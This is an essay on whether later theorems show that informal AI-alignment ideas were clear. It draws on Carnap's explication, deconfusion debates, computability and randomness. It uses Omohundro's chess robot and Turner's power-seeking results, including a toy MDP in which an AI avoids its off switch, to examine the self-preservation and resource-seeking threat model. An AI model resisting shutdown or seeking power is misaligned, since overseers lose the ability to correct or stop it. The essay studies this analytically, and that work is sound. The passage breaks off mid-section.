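# Does a later theorem show that an informal alignment idea was clear?

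## What does it mean to say that a theorem shows an idea was clear?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Much of its early theory was prose. In talks, essays and blog posts, a small group of researchers used everyday words and imagined machines to argue that very capable systems would resist shutdown or follow their instructions literally with bad results. Later researchers wrote mathematical definitions for several of these ideas and proved theorems about them. An informal concept is an idea expressed only in ordinary words and examples. A formalization is a mathematical definition or model that someone offers as a precise version of such a concept.

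Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would protect itself and would want "basic resources (space, time, free energy and matter)", because more of these help with almost any goal. A chess robot, for example, would try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess once it is off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, published in 2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, cited Omohundro among the sources of the idea and proved that in many simple mathematical environments, seeking power is optimal for most goals. They used their own definition of "power", whereas Omohundro had spoken of "resources". Whether their proof shows that the idea was already clear in 2008 depends on what "clear" means and on exactly what the theorem is about.

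### A robot with four states

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), which a simplified version of the chess robot can illustrate. An MDP has states, which are the situations an agent can be in, and actions, which move the agent between states, sometimes with an element of chance. Suppose the robot has four states: Waiting, Off, Checkers and Chess. In Waiting, it can let its owner switch it off, which moves it to Off permanently, or it can start playing, which moves it to Checkers. In Checkers, it can stay or move to Chess, where it remains.

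A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every time step it spends there. Suppose the reward is 1 in Chess, 0.5 in Off and 0 in the other two states. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, where the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every state, and its value is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects by following it. Starting from Waiting, accepting shutdown has value 0.5γ/(1 − γ). Heading for Chess takes one step longer and has value γ²/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, these values are 4.5 and 8.1, so the optimal policy, the one with the highest value, is to avoid the switch. When γ is below 0.5, accepting shutdown has the higher value, so an optimal robot lets its owner turn it off.

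The optimal choice depends on the rewards. If only Off gives a reward, accepting shutdown is optimal however patient the robot is. Turner and colleagues' result is about most reward functions rather than any particular one. In this toy example, if the rewards are drawn independently at random from the same range, then for a very patient robot each of the three states where it can stay is best a third of the time. The robot is on in two of those states, so staying on is optimal for two thirds of the draws.

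Omohundro himself spoke of a utility function, a term from economics for a function that assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. This is more general than a reward function because an outcome can be a whole history. For example, the robot's utility function might rank ten rounds of checkers, followed by chess for ever, above everything else. No choice of four rewards reproduces that preference. As the number of rounds grows, the policy's value always rises, always falls or stays the same, so it can't peak at ten. Adding states that count the rounds can fix this, but it produces a different MDP, and someone has to decide which of the two the original words meant. Omohundro had told the audience, "I don't care what the goal is," but anyone who writes down a model has to specify to some extent what kind of goal the robot can have.

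### Three things "clear" can mean

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce examined the definition given in logic textbooks, that a clear idea is one people recognize wherever they meet it and never mistake for another. He thought hardly anyone has ideas that are clear in this literal sense, and that in a looser sense clarity means only familiarity with ordinary cases, "a subjective feeling of mastery which may be entirely mistaken". The textbooks ranked distinct ideas above clear ones, and called an idea distinct if one can define it precisely in abstract terms. Peirce complained that Descartes had never noticed the difference between an idea seeming clear and being clear.

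Calling an idea clear can mean at least three things, which are easy to mix up. One is that people agree about which cases the idea covers. They would agree about the examples of "acquiring resources" in the 2008 talk, such as a chess robot that breaks into other machines and copies itself. They would be less likely to agree about a robot that makes itself so useful that nobody wants to unplug it.

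Another is determinacy, which means that the idea picks out one definite thing, whether or not people can recognize it. "A position from which White can force a win" is determinate because the rules of chess settle whether each position qualifies, though strong players may disagree about many of them. An idea that lacks determinacy has what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, says roughly that a word has open texture if an object could turn up for which neither established usage nor the non-linguistic facts settle whether the word applies.

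The last is coherence, meaning that people can reason with the idea without contradicting themselves. Shapiro's example of an idea that lacked it is "same size". Two principles seemed to be part of the idea: a whole is larger than its part, and two collections are the same size if their members pair off exactly. The principles conflict only for infinite collections. For example, the even numbers are only a part of the whole numbers, yet each whole number pairs off with its double and nothing is left over. So people could agree on every finite case for centuries while holding principles that contradict each other.

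An idea can be clear in all these ways and still be false. The claim "Every reward function makes it optimal for the robot to stay on" is clear, but a reward function that gives reward only in Off is a counterexample. An idea can also be useful without being clear. Euclid proved theorems about polyhedra (solids with flat faces), although Shapiro argues that nothing at the time determined whether a solid shaped like a picture frame counted as one.

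A theorem does not bear equally on all of these. Turner and colleagues' proofs show that the quantity they named "power" is definite and that people can reason about it without contradiction, provided the underlying mathematics is consistent. The proofs don't show how the audience in Memphis would have sorted hard cases, or whether the audience's words had already picked out this quantity rather than a similar one. About the old words, they directly show only that at least one coherent reading is possible.

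An informal idea may have other coherent readings. Mathematicians today follow Georg Cantor, who counted infinite collections as the same size when their members can be paired off, and gave up the principle that the whole is always larger than the part. Mancosu (2009), in *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*, asked whether that outcome was inevitable. Shapiro reports the answer that a consistent theory can keep the part smaller than the whole and drop the pairing principle, though it is less elegant and needs some rather ad hoc choices. A person who knew only Cantor's theorems might well have concluded that "same size" had always meant what Cantor meant by it.

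### Three histories behind one theorem

The result about power could relate to the earlier informal idea in different ways. The idea may already have been clear, in which case Omohundro and his readers had a definite notion and Turner and colleagues wrote it down. The formal work may have made the idea clear, because choosing a definition settled questions that the words had left open. Or the theorem may be about something else that now goes by the same name, in which case the old idea is as clear or unclear as it was before.

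Shapiro draws a related division among mathematical notions. In the first case the notion was clear all along, as Kurt Gödel and George Boolos believed of sets. They held that a single coherent notion of set had been there from the start and that the axioms describe it. In the second case one word covers several coherent notions, each of which needs its own description. In the third case there was no coherent notion to begin with. Mathematicians can sharpen it in incompatible ways, and they have to choose among them by asking what they want the notion for. Formal work makes something clear in both the second and third cases, but the early users deserve more credit in the second, where they already had coherent notions, than in the third, where the people who wrote the definition supplied much of the content.

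Researchers can easily end up with a theorem about something other than the original idea, and one alignment researcher has described doing so. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, an essay on clearing up muddled concepts, Adam Shimi (2021) warned colleagues against rushing to an ad hoc definition and then studying that definition. Shimi argued that researchers are so relieved to be doing mathematics again that they skip checking whether the definition fits the original idea. The example was Shimi's own earlier attempt to define goal-directedness, and another researcher, John Wentworth, had to point out what was wrong with it.

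The printed theorem could be identical in all three histories. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the proof: how people used the word before it was defined, which cases they would have insisted on, and which rival definitions somebody tried and dropped. Whether the idea stayed the same may sometimes have no answer. Waismann thought that to ask whether a word has kept its meaning over a long stretch of time is "to operate with too blurred an expression", and Shapiro agrees that for notions with open texture the question need not have a determinate answer. This limits the inquiry, though perhaps less than it seems to, because one can still ask which cases the earlier usage settled and whether the definition agrees with them.

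### Deconfusion

Some alignment researchers call the work of getting from an informal idea to a theorem "deconfusion". Nate Soares, writing in 2018 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, described MIRI's aim as deconfusion, meaning getting to where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His first example was infinity. At ten he was asking what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and he thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, though he was no better a mathematician than they had been, because others had since worked out coherent concepts that he could learn. Of the three senses of clarity, deconfusion is closest to coherence, but it also requires that the coherent concepts can be taught.

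Soares also made a historical claim relevant to the 2008 case, that many researchers held mostly correct intuitions long before anyone formalized them. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams to convey what he understood about electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell, having read Faraday, put it into three lines. Archimedes did useful work in calculus many centuries before calculus was developed enough for one person to teach it to another. If that is the usual course of events, a later theorem is decent evidence for the earlier intuition. But Soares's examples are all successes, and to know how often a confident intuition turns out mostly right, one would also need a count of the intuitions that came to nothing, which he doesn't give. The infinity example is also less straightforward than it looks, because Cantor's solution was not the only consistent one.

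Soares also did not make a theorem the test of success. To illustrate progress on AI risk, he recalled the circular conversations of 1998, when people would say things like "we could just unplug it". He said a fourteen-year-old can now skip all that by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which makes its argument in prose. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguished two of the justifications that people had given for MIRI's style of research. The case from deconfusion does not require the research to end in a precise theory, since being much less confused may be enough to help. The stronger case, from precise specification, requires a theory of rational agency exact enough for engineers to build an agent from it.

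Many who work in this tradition still hope for formal results. *Deconfusion*, an undated wiki page, says that researchers in agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that MIRI began, have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have provable properties. The page adds that the work has not yet succeeded. Someone may later formalize these researchers' ideas, as Maxwell did Faraday's, or no one may, and the researchers can't tell which from the strength of their intuitions.

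### Does clearing up an idea mean formalizing it?

In the summer of 2021, Shimi and Rob Bensinger of MIRI debated how deconfusion relates to formalization. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, Shimi (2021) objected to an older MIRI piece that described philosophy turning into mathematics and mathematics into engineering, writing, "What matters is deconfusion, not formalization." Bensinger replied that the two had never been opposed. He counted the older piece's main example, Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causality, as deconfusion about causality rather than "merely formalizing" it.

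The commenter dxu then made the stronger claim that if you have truly cleared up an idea for yourself, formalizing it should take little further effort, and that being unable to do so is a warning sign that you are still confused. One of dxu's examples of an idea being clarified and then formalized was Turner's research on power-seeking. Shimi replied that people need concepts for particular purposes, that many of these purposes, perhaps most, don't call for mathematics, and that a good number of the field's most valuable ideas had no formalization. Shimi called the formal work on power-seeking promising but said that one could not yet apply it unambiguously to all convergent subgoals, the intermediate aims that help with a wide range of final goals.

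By the end, dxu and Shimi disagreed less than it had seemed. dxu's final version was that a complete deconfusion will "almost by definition, admit to a natural formalization", and that anyone who writes that formalization down will find it evident that it captures the essence of the original idea. Shimi accepted this, saying that someone who has totally cleared up a concept should be able to write it as a mathematical model or a program. They also agreed that formalizing a concept doesn't prove it has been cleared up, because people can formalize too early or produce a definition that misses what they wanted to talk about.

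Shimi and dxu still disagreed about everything short of complete deconfusion. For dxu, trying to write the formalism is a necessary check on whether you understand as much as you think you do, so good research will produce formalisms that look premature or pointless along the way. Shimi thought that partial clarity is often enough for the purpose at hand, and worried that people neglect the intuitions mathematics was supposed to serve because the mathematics looks so much more like serious research.

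Neither position supports inferring from the 2021 theorem that the 2008 idea was clear. Both held that a completely clear idea can be formalized, but the inference requires the converse, that an idea that can be formalized was completely clear, and both rejected that. Also, someone who can formalize an idea today may understand it today, but this doesn't show what Omohundro's audience understood thirteen years earlier. The words "almost by definition" call for some caution too, because if being formalizable is part of what "complete deconfusion" means, the shared claim is safe but tells us little about any actual idea.

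The most useful part of dxu's position for judging a real case is probably the requirement that the essence of the old idea be evident in the new definition. Someone has to judge that by looking, and their judgement is open to Peirce's worry about the feeling of mastery. dxu offered the work on power-seeking as an example of an idea successfully cleared up, while Shimi thought the same work had not yet achieved that.

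## How can a formal definition be compared with the idea it came from?

Shimi and dxu disagreed about the same work on power-seeking, probably in part because neither had stated a standard for when a definition fits an idea. Philosophers have argued about such standards since the 1940s, when the logician Rudolf Carnap began to write about explication, his word for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves the same purposes.

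### Carnap's four criteria

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, an explication begins by informally clarifying the old concept with examples and saying which of its uses matter. Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, for instance, covers "true sentence" but not "true friend". The next step is to construct the new concept, which Carnap judged by four criteria, each a matter of degree. Similarity means that people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Exactness means that explicit rules connect it to a system of other concepts. Fruitfulness means that it helps people to state general laws or prove theorems. Simplicity matters only for choosing between candidates that do equally well on the other three.

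*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) describes Carnap's example of replacing "warmer", which depends on our sensations, with temperature. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers supply exact rules, temperature appears in the ideal gas law, and both the rules and the law are simple. Carnap did not require the new concept to match the old one closely. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, and zoologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful in biology. Astronomers did much the same in 2006 when they defined "planet" in a way that excludes Pluto.

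A definition can meet Carnap's standards very well without showing that the old idea was clear. Exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity are reasons to prefer the new concept, and only similarity concerns how it relates to the old one. Explication is also worth doing only when the old concept isn't clear enough for the purpose at hand.

Carnap's explication of "confirms" turned out to need two definitions. When scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, they may mean that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, or that the evidence makes it more likely than it was. A test result that raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis in the second sense, but the patient probably doesn't have the disease. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other.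 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some of those principles are true of the first sense and others of the second, and the absurd result depends on mixing them. Carnap himself had failed to separate the two senses in places in the first edition of his 1950 book on probability. People who didn't distinguish them could have had a good reason for each principle and still have contradicted themselves.

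### Does explication change the subject?

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication cannot solve philosophical problems about ordinary concepts. He wrote that replacing an ordinary concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject", like giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder thinks that later writers oversimplified this objection, and reconstructs it with a puzzle. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to think only one of them is wrong, so perhaps the plate is neither. If Jessica and Luke talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because at least one of them has misjudged what a thermometer would show. But this doesn't explain what was wrong with the original argument or why it seemed convincing.

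Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, handy for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses the bacteriologist of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife correctly. De Benedetto (2023) takes this reply to mean that whether a concept is exact enough depends on the task. Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends explication, answered that the comparison fails because the bacteriologist avoids the accusation only by having a problem that was never about the pocketknife.

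Maher's answer seems right, and it helps show when Strawson's objection matters. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot will resist shutdown can use whatever definition gives the best predictions. But someone who asks whether Omohundro's audience had a clear idea in 2008 is asking about the original informal idea, so a definition that changes the subject fails to answer the question, however good the new concept is.

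The philosophers Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck describe a further difficulty, which they call the paradox of adequate formalization. A formalization has to be faithful to the informal idea, but to be worth producing, it should also reveal something people could not see in that idea. The more closely it matches the idea, the less people seem able to learn from it. Dutilh Novaes and Reck advise accepting some mismatch and formalizing anyway.

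The paradox looks weaker for ideas that are determinate. For example, "a position from which White can force a win" can be defined exactly, yet programmers who applied the definition to endings with only a few pieces found wins that grandmasters had not known about. People rarely see everything that follows from their own concepts, so a faithful definition can still surprise them, though it should rarely surprise them about cases they were already sure of.

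### Reading the mathematics backwards

Alex Turner, first author on the power-seeking proofs, proposed a more demanding standard in *Math That Clicks* and credited Andrew Critch with making it explicit. Turner calls it a two-way correspondence. Examples of the idea should lead to the formula, and someone who knows the ordinary idea should immediately recognize it in the formula, even after you remove the suggestive names.

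In the example, a castaway has to define "gaining information" before being rescued. The castaway thinks about estimating the bias of a coin. The probability of the true hypothesis rises as the flips come in, so perhaps gaining information about a hypothesis means that its probability goes up. Memorizing facts for a history class and hearing a friend's address both seem to fit this definition. In symbols, the gain is roughly P(h|e) − P(h), the probability of hypothesis h after seeing evidence e minus its probability before.

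Suppose an astronomer who is sure of Newton's mechanics learns that Mercury's orbit does not shift as the theory predicts, and so assigns the theory a lower probability. The astronomer has then lost information about the theory by the castaway's definition, even though the observation was very informative.

Someone who saw only P(h|e) − P(h) would think of growing confidence, not information. This difference is one measure of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, in Carnap's sense of making it more likely, so the castaway's formula is a reasonable definition of a different concept, confirmation. The mistake went unnoticed because in every example the castaway tried, the informative evidence also confirmed the hypothesis.

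Turner also listed pieces of mathematics that do suggest their English names. One was contractions, which Turner said bring points closer together. A commenter corrected this, pointing out that a contraction mapping must multiply every distance by at most some fixed factor below 1. A mapping that multiplies one distance by 0.9, the next by 0.99, the next by 0.999, and so on towards 1 brings points closer together but isn't a contraction.

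The difference matters because of a theorem that a contraction always leaves exactly one point where it was, in a space with no missing points. The commenter said that the theorem fails for the looser idea and left the counterexample to the reader. One counterexample is the rule that sends x to x + 1/x, for numbers from 1 upwards. It brings every pair of numbers closer together but moves every number, since 1/x is never zero. Turner replied that the backward direction still holds, because a contraction does bring points together, and accepted that the forward direction does not. A reader can evidently recover the right idea from a definition and still be wrong to apply the theorem to everything the idea covers.

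### What is wrong with an ad-hoc definition?

John Wentworth, who had found the fault in Shimi's definition of goal-directedness, later argued against ad-hoc definitions in general. He illustrates the argument with an invented episode from the history of telephones. Engineers want to keep a secret message X from leaking into a signal Y that outsiders can see. They measure information with the correlation coefficient, which reflects how closely two quantities follow a straight line. They design the system so that the correlation is zero, but the enemy still reads the messages.

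For example, suppose a message X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Y be X². Two quantities have zero correlation if the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Here the product XY is X³, which averages 0, and X also averages 0, so the correlation is 0. Yet an outsider who sees Y = 0 knows the whole message, and one who sees Y = 1 knows that X is not 0.

In Wentworth's story, Claude Shannon then offers the engineers his own measure, mutual information, which is the average number of bits a sender saves in communicating X if the receiver already knows Y. Without Y, each value of X takes an average of log₂ 3 bits, about 1.585, if the sender encodes many values together. With Y, the sender has nothing left to send a third of the time and one bit to send, for the sign, the other two thirds, for an average of about 0.667 bits. The saving is about 0.918 bits.

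Wentworth thinks the arguments for the correlation coefficient never singled it out. Suppose the engineers like the squared correlation because it is 0 when X and Y are independent and 1 when Y is a copy of X. The squared correlation between e^X and e^Y has both properties too. In the example above, the squared correlation is 0 between X and Y but about 0.07 between e^X and e^Y. The engineers' arguments support both measures equally, so they had no particular reason to expect that relying on either one would keep a secret. Wentworth compares the arguments to a set of equations with many solutions, an analogy from Shimi. By contrast, the argument about bits saved leaves only one formula, apart from a couple of approximations.

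How well a definition fits the original idea is separate from how rigorous it is. The correlation coefficient has an exact definition, and statisticians have proved many theorems about it. In the comments, Wentworth even argued that the infinitesimals of early calculus were less ad hoc, at least at first, than the limits that replaced them, although infinitesimals had no rigorous foundation yet. If that is right, a theorem is poor evidence that its definition fits the original idea.

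### Moving the dispute to the axioms

Turner recommends, when possible, writing down the properties that a quantity obviously ought to have and proving that only one quantity has them all. For the information in an event, Turner lists four properties: the surer you are that something will happen, the less you expect to learn from it; information is never negative; totally predictable events give none; and the information from independent events adds up.

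Let s(p) be the information gained by seeing an event of probability p. Two independent events with probabilities p and q both happen with probability pq, so the last property requires s(pq) = s(p) + s(q). The only functions that satisfy this and fall as p rises are −log p and its positive multiples, and using base 2 gives the information in bits. Averaging −log₂ p over the three values of X gives the 1.585 bits above. This definition also solves the castaway's problem with Mercury, because an observation that the astronomer thought very improbable now carries a lot of information.

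A uniqueness theorem of this kind narrows the disagreement about a definition, though it doesn't settle whether the definition is right. Critics have to say which property they reject or think is badly formalized. Turner gives the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as another example. It derives expected utility from a few axioms about preferences between gambles, so someone who rejects expected utility has to reject at least one of the axioms.

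A comment on Wentworth's essay makes this comparison for information. Suppose someone has picked a whole number from 1 to 10. Learning whether it is odd or even gives one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5. The second fact is much more useful for a decision that depends on the number's size. The commenter wanted a measure that gives partial credit for getting close to the right answer.

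The problem starts with the notation s(p), which assumes that information depends only on probabilities and not on how near one answer is to another. None of Turner's four properties is at fault, so a critic who checks only that list would miss the assumption. How persuasive a uniqueness proof is depends on all its assumptions, including the unlisted ones.

Another commenter raised a problem about computing power. If someone scrambles a random number X and X + 1 separately with a cryptographically strong function, the two results have a great deal of mutual information, but nobody with a realistic computer could find the connection without X. If the engineers insist on zero mutual information, they will be safe but will also rule out most of the encryption people rely on.

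### Three dissimilar uses

These objections come from different uses of the word "information", and Wentworth advises looking for such differences on purpose. Shimi had described Wentworth's method as formalizing a concept for one application and unifying the results for other applications later. In the discussion under Shimi's essay on the traps of formalization, Wentworth replied that the other applications can't be put off indefinitely. Wentworth expected to need at least three to clear up a concept, and compared the process to triangulating a point on a map. Wentworth recommended choosing uses that are as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing.

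Shimi also warned in the essay that, besides rushing into an ad-hoc definition, researchers can go wrong by judging a definition as mathematicians would, by how sophisticated, elegant or general it is. Shimi thought that most work of this sort needs only basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions, and that an elegant model is incomplete if it loses a crucial detail of the concept. This warning was for people with a background in mathematics or computer science, while Shimi told philosophers and social scientists to try building more formal models. The warning also bears on Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness, since a definition that yields many theorems is attractive to a mathematician whether or not it fits the concept.

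Three quite different uses of "information" are keeping a secret from an enemy with unlimited computing power, keeping one from an enemy with ordinary computers, and making a decision that depends on size. Each seems to call for a different measure. On Wentworth's map the lines don't meet at a point, so the ordinary word probably covers several concepts, one of which Shannon defined extremely well.

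### Four tests and four verdicts

These arguments suggest four tests for a formal definition in alignment. One is whether it sorts the agreed cases correctly. Sereni (2024), in *Definitions and Mathematical Knowledge*, describes how people check whether a definition is too strict, leaving out cases they want, or too loose, then adjust it and check again. After such adjustments, a good fit with the examples used to build the definition is only weak evidence. Cases that people were sure of before the definition existed provide better evidence, since people who have learned a definition tend to sort by it. Psychological experiments can also help. In one that Pinder describes, Jonah Schupbach had people watch balls being drawn from one of two urns and rate how well each urn explained the draws. On average, Schupbach's preferred formula for explanatory power came closer to their ratings than any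 rival formula.

Another test, based on Turner's standard, is whether a reader can recover the idea from the mathematics. It only works if someone hides the names first, because readers who see a quantity labeled "power" will think of power whatever the formula is.

Another test is whether independent definitions agree. If people who start from different uses or assumptions arrive at equivalent definitions, as they did for computability in the 1930s, they were probably all trying to define the same idea. Definitions that merely copy one another's assumptions don't count as independent.

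The remaining test is whether the conclusion people drew informally still follows. Pinder reports that Maher uses explication to prove or refute an exact version of a claim, then translates the argument back into ordinary words and checks whether it still seems sound. Maher tried this on the claim that seeing something that is both F and G confirms the law that all F are G. Making the claim exact showed that it was ambiguous, because it left out what else the observer already knows. He then assumed that the observer knows nothing else, and proved that the claim is false on his preferred definition of confirmation. Pinder cautions that such an argument depends on saying precisely how the old and new concepts resemble each other.

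This test is important in alignment because the informal ideas were steps in arguments about danger. In the four-state example, Omohundro's conclusion that the chess robot would resist shutdown follows only if γ is above 0.5. Anyone who restates the result in words has to add the condition that the robot cares enough about the future.

Depending on how a definition does on these tests, it can receive one of four verdicts.

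| Verdict | Relation to the informal idea | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | The definition matches the idea | Computability |
| Narrowed | It covers only part of the idea | "Contraction mapping" for "brings points closer together" |
| Split | The idea divides into several concepts that are not equivalent | "Confirms" as "makes likely" and as "makes likelier" |
| Replaced | The definition is about something else | "Gaining information" as a rise in confidence |

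The tests provide evidence for a verdict but don't determine it. A definition that leaves out agreed cases has probably narrowed the idea. If readers recover a different idea from the definition, it has probably replaced the original. When independent definitions disagree, the idea may have split, or one of the definitions may just be bad. People can accept the same test results and still differ about the verdict. For example, temperature agrees with most judgements of what is warmer but leaves out how things feel. A physicist might say that it narrows the old concept to the part worth measuring, while Strawson would presumably have said that it replaces the old concept. They would disagree about which uses of "warm" mattered, and Carnap wanted people to settle that before they constructed a definition.

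## What happened when informal ideas in mathematics and science became formal?

Older ideas are easier to judge because people have had decades to attack the definitions. Logicians defined computability in the 1930s, and few people now dispute their definition. Mathematicians still work with several rival definitions of randomness. Karl Popper's definition of closeness to the truth lasted about a decade. Jon Kleinberg's axioms for clustering, a common task in data analysis, contradicted one another.

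### Computability

Some methods, such as long division, need patience but no insight. The mathematician David Hilbert asked whether a method of this kind could separate mathematical truths from falsehoods. Logicians could show that the answer was yes by finding such a method, but to show that it was no, they had to know exactly what counted as a method.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proposed definitions of what a person can compute by following a method. Church worked with formulas for building functions, and Turing with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the definitions looked very different but turned out to define the same set of functions. The Church-Turing thesis, often called Church's thesis, is the claim that the functions in this set are exactly those a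 person could compute by following a method.

Turing arrived at his machine by thinking about a person calculating on paper. *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (Smith 2010) describes the limits he noticed. If a method used infinitely many symbols, some would look so alike that nobody could tell them apart. A person can take in only a limited part of the page at a glance, and can't jump to a place any distance away without some way of recognizing where to go. Each step therefore depends on and changes only a limited number of symbols, so a simple machine can copy it. Turing limited only the individual steps, so the person may take any finite number of them and use as much paper as they need.

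In *Squeezing arguments* (2010), Smith counts two things as evidence for the Church-Turing thesis: the agreement between different definitions of computability and the failure of every search for a counterexample. Church and Turing started from such different ideas that their definitions count as independent. Their agreement still doesn't prove the thesis, because independent definitions can share a mistake.

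Formal definitions of computability can also agree on the right functions without explaining what "computable" means. Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but argues that Turing's explanation is circular. Turing's machines work on symbols and the thesis is about numbers, so we have to specify which symbols stand for which numbers. Suppose we write the number n as n strokes, followed by Y if the nth computer program eventually stops and by N if it runs forever. A trivial machine could then tell us whether the nth program stops by reading the last letter, although no machine can do this for every n in ordinary notation. To exclude this notation, we have to require that people can compute which number a string of symbols stands for, which relies on the idea we were trying to explain.

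### Trapping an idea between two definitions

The logician Georg Kreisel found a way to prove that an informal concept covers exactly the same cases as a formal one. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) cites a 1967 paper by Kreisel as the classic source. The method needs one formal concept strict enough that everything it covers clearly falls under the informal idea, and another loose enough that it clearly covers everything the informal idea does. Finding such a pair is easy. For example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but this doesn't settle which men between those heights are tall. If someone can prove that everything under the loose concept also falls under the strict one, the informal idea must cover exactly the same cases as both.

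Kreisel applied this to logical validity. Roughly, an argument is valid because of its form if no reinterpretation of its words, apart from logical words such as "all" and "not", makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This definition is vague because it doesn't specify which objects a reinterpretation may be about. Kreisel's strict concept was provability in a standard system of rules. Each rule preserves truth, so any argument that can be proved in the system is valid.

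An argument meets the loose concept if it has no counterexample about the whole numbers. "Some dogs are brown, so all dogs are brown" has one, because if "dogs" means numbers and "brown" means even, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. This surely counts as a reinterpretation, so the argument is not valid. Logicians had already proved that in first-order logic, which covers words like "and", "not", "all" and "some", every argument with no such counterexample has a proof. The strict and loose concepts therefore cover the same arguments, and so does the vague one between them.

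Smith argues that a squeezing argument works only on an idea that people have already made precise. With its words understood normally, "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" can't have a true premise and a false conclusion, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether it is valid. It is invalid under Kreisel's explanation, because "water" and "H₂O" aren't logical words and can be reinterpreted to make the premise true and the conclusion false. Smith thinks ordinary talk of what we can compute is just as unsettled, since it leaves open whether a person or a machine does the computing, what laws of nature apply and whether the answer has to arrive in a reasonable time. The idea becomes definite enough for a squeezing argument only after someone specifies a limited agent that follows simple rules, with no limit on time or paper.

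Smith believes a squeezing argument then also succeeds for computability. The strict side is easy, since a person can follow a Turing machine's instructions. The loose side is harder because Turing assumed a tape with a fixed layout, while real people insert extra pages and throw old ones away. Smith relaxes Turing's conditions to allow for this. *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, by Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar G., raises three objections to the proof. One of the two writers had argued earlier that the thesis is false because human minds can compute more than Turing machines can.

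Mathematicians could reason soundly about the sharpened idea without defining it formally. Smith's example concerns the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose length it fixes in advance. If we list them as f₁, f₂, f₃, ..., we can define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can compute g by finding the nth function on the list, working out its value at n and adding one. But g differs from every function on the list, so it isn't primitive recursive. Textbooks rightly call it a theorem that some computable functions aren't primitive recursive, although the proof uses "computable" in the informal sense.

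Church and Turing captured a sharpened idea of computability. They narrowed the looser idea, but part of the narrowing happened in ordinary words. According to *Human-Effective Computability*, Kreisel regarded Turing's analysis as an especially successful case of informal rigour, meaning careful reasoning about a concept before it has a formal definition.

### Randomness

Suppose letters on a table spell ROMA. Mathematicians had argued since the eighteenth century about whether such a result is a reason to doubt that the letters fell there by chance, given that every other order was equally likely. In 1919, Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician, tried to define a random sequence and build probability theory on the definition (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009, *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*).

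Von Mises considered infinite sequences, such as endless coin tosses with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. He required the proportion of 1s to approach a limit, and to approach the same limit in any infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. A selection rule decides whether to include a toss without looking at its result, though it may look at earlier ones. In 101010..., the proportion of 1s approaches a half, but a rule that picks every other toss, starting with the first, gets only 1s. A gambler who bet on heads for just those tosses would always win. Von Mises said his requirement expressed the principle that no gambling system can beat the odds.

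Von Mises had not said exactly what a rule is. If every mathematical function counts, no sequence of coin tosses is random, since for any sequence some function picks out exactly the 1s. Popper and two other writers proposed allowing only rules that check whether the last few tosses match a given pattern. But a simple program can generate sequences that pass all of these rules, and von Mises refused to call a predictable sequence random. Abraham Wald then proved that for any list of rules, even an infinite one, some sequences pass them all. In 1940 Church proposed allowing the computable rules, using the definition of computability that had just succeeded.

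Jean Ville, then a doctoral student in Paris, had already found that no list of rules would be enough. A method that Wald used to construct sequences shows why. It sorts the tosses according to which rules would pick them, then fills in each class with 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Suppose the only rule is to pick the toss after each 1. Wald's method then gives 1, 1, 0, 0, repeating forever. The tosses that follow a 1 are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so in the long run the rule picks as many 1s as 0s. Yet the 0s never outnumber the 1s at any point in the sequence. With more rules the pattern is harder to see, but this is still true. In real tosses of a fair coin, the lead switches between 1s and 0s infinitely often with probability 1.

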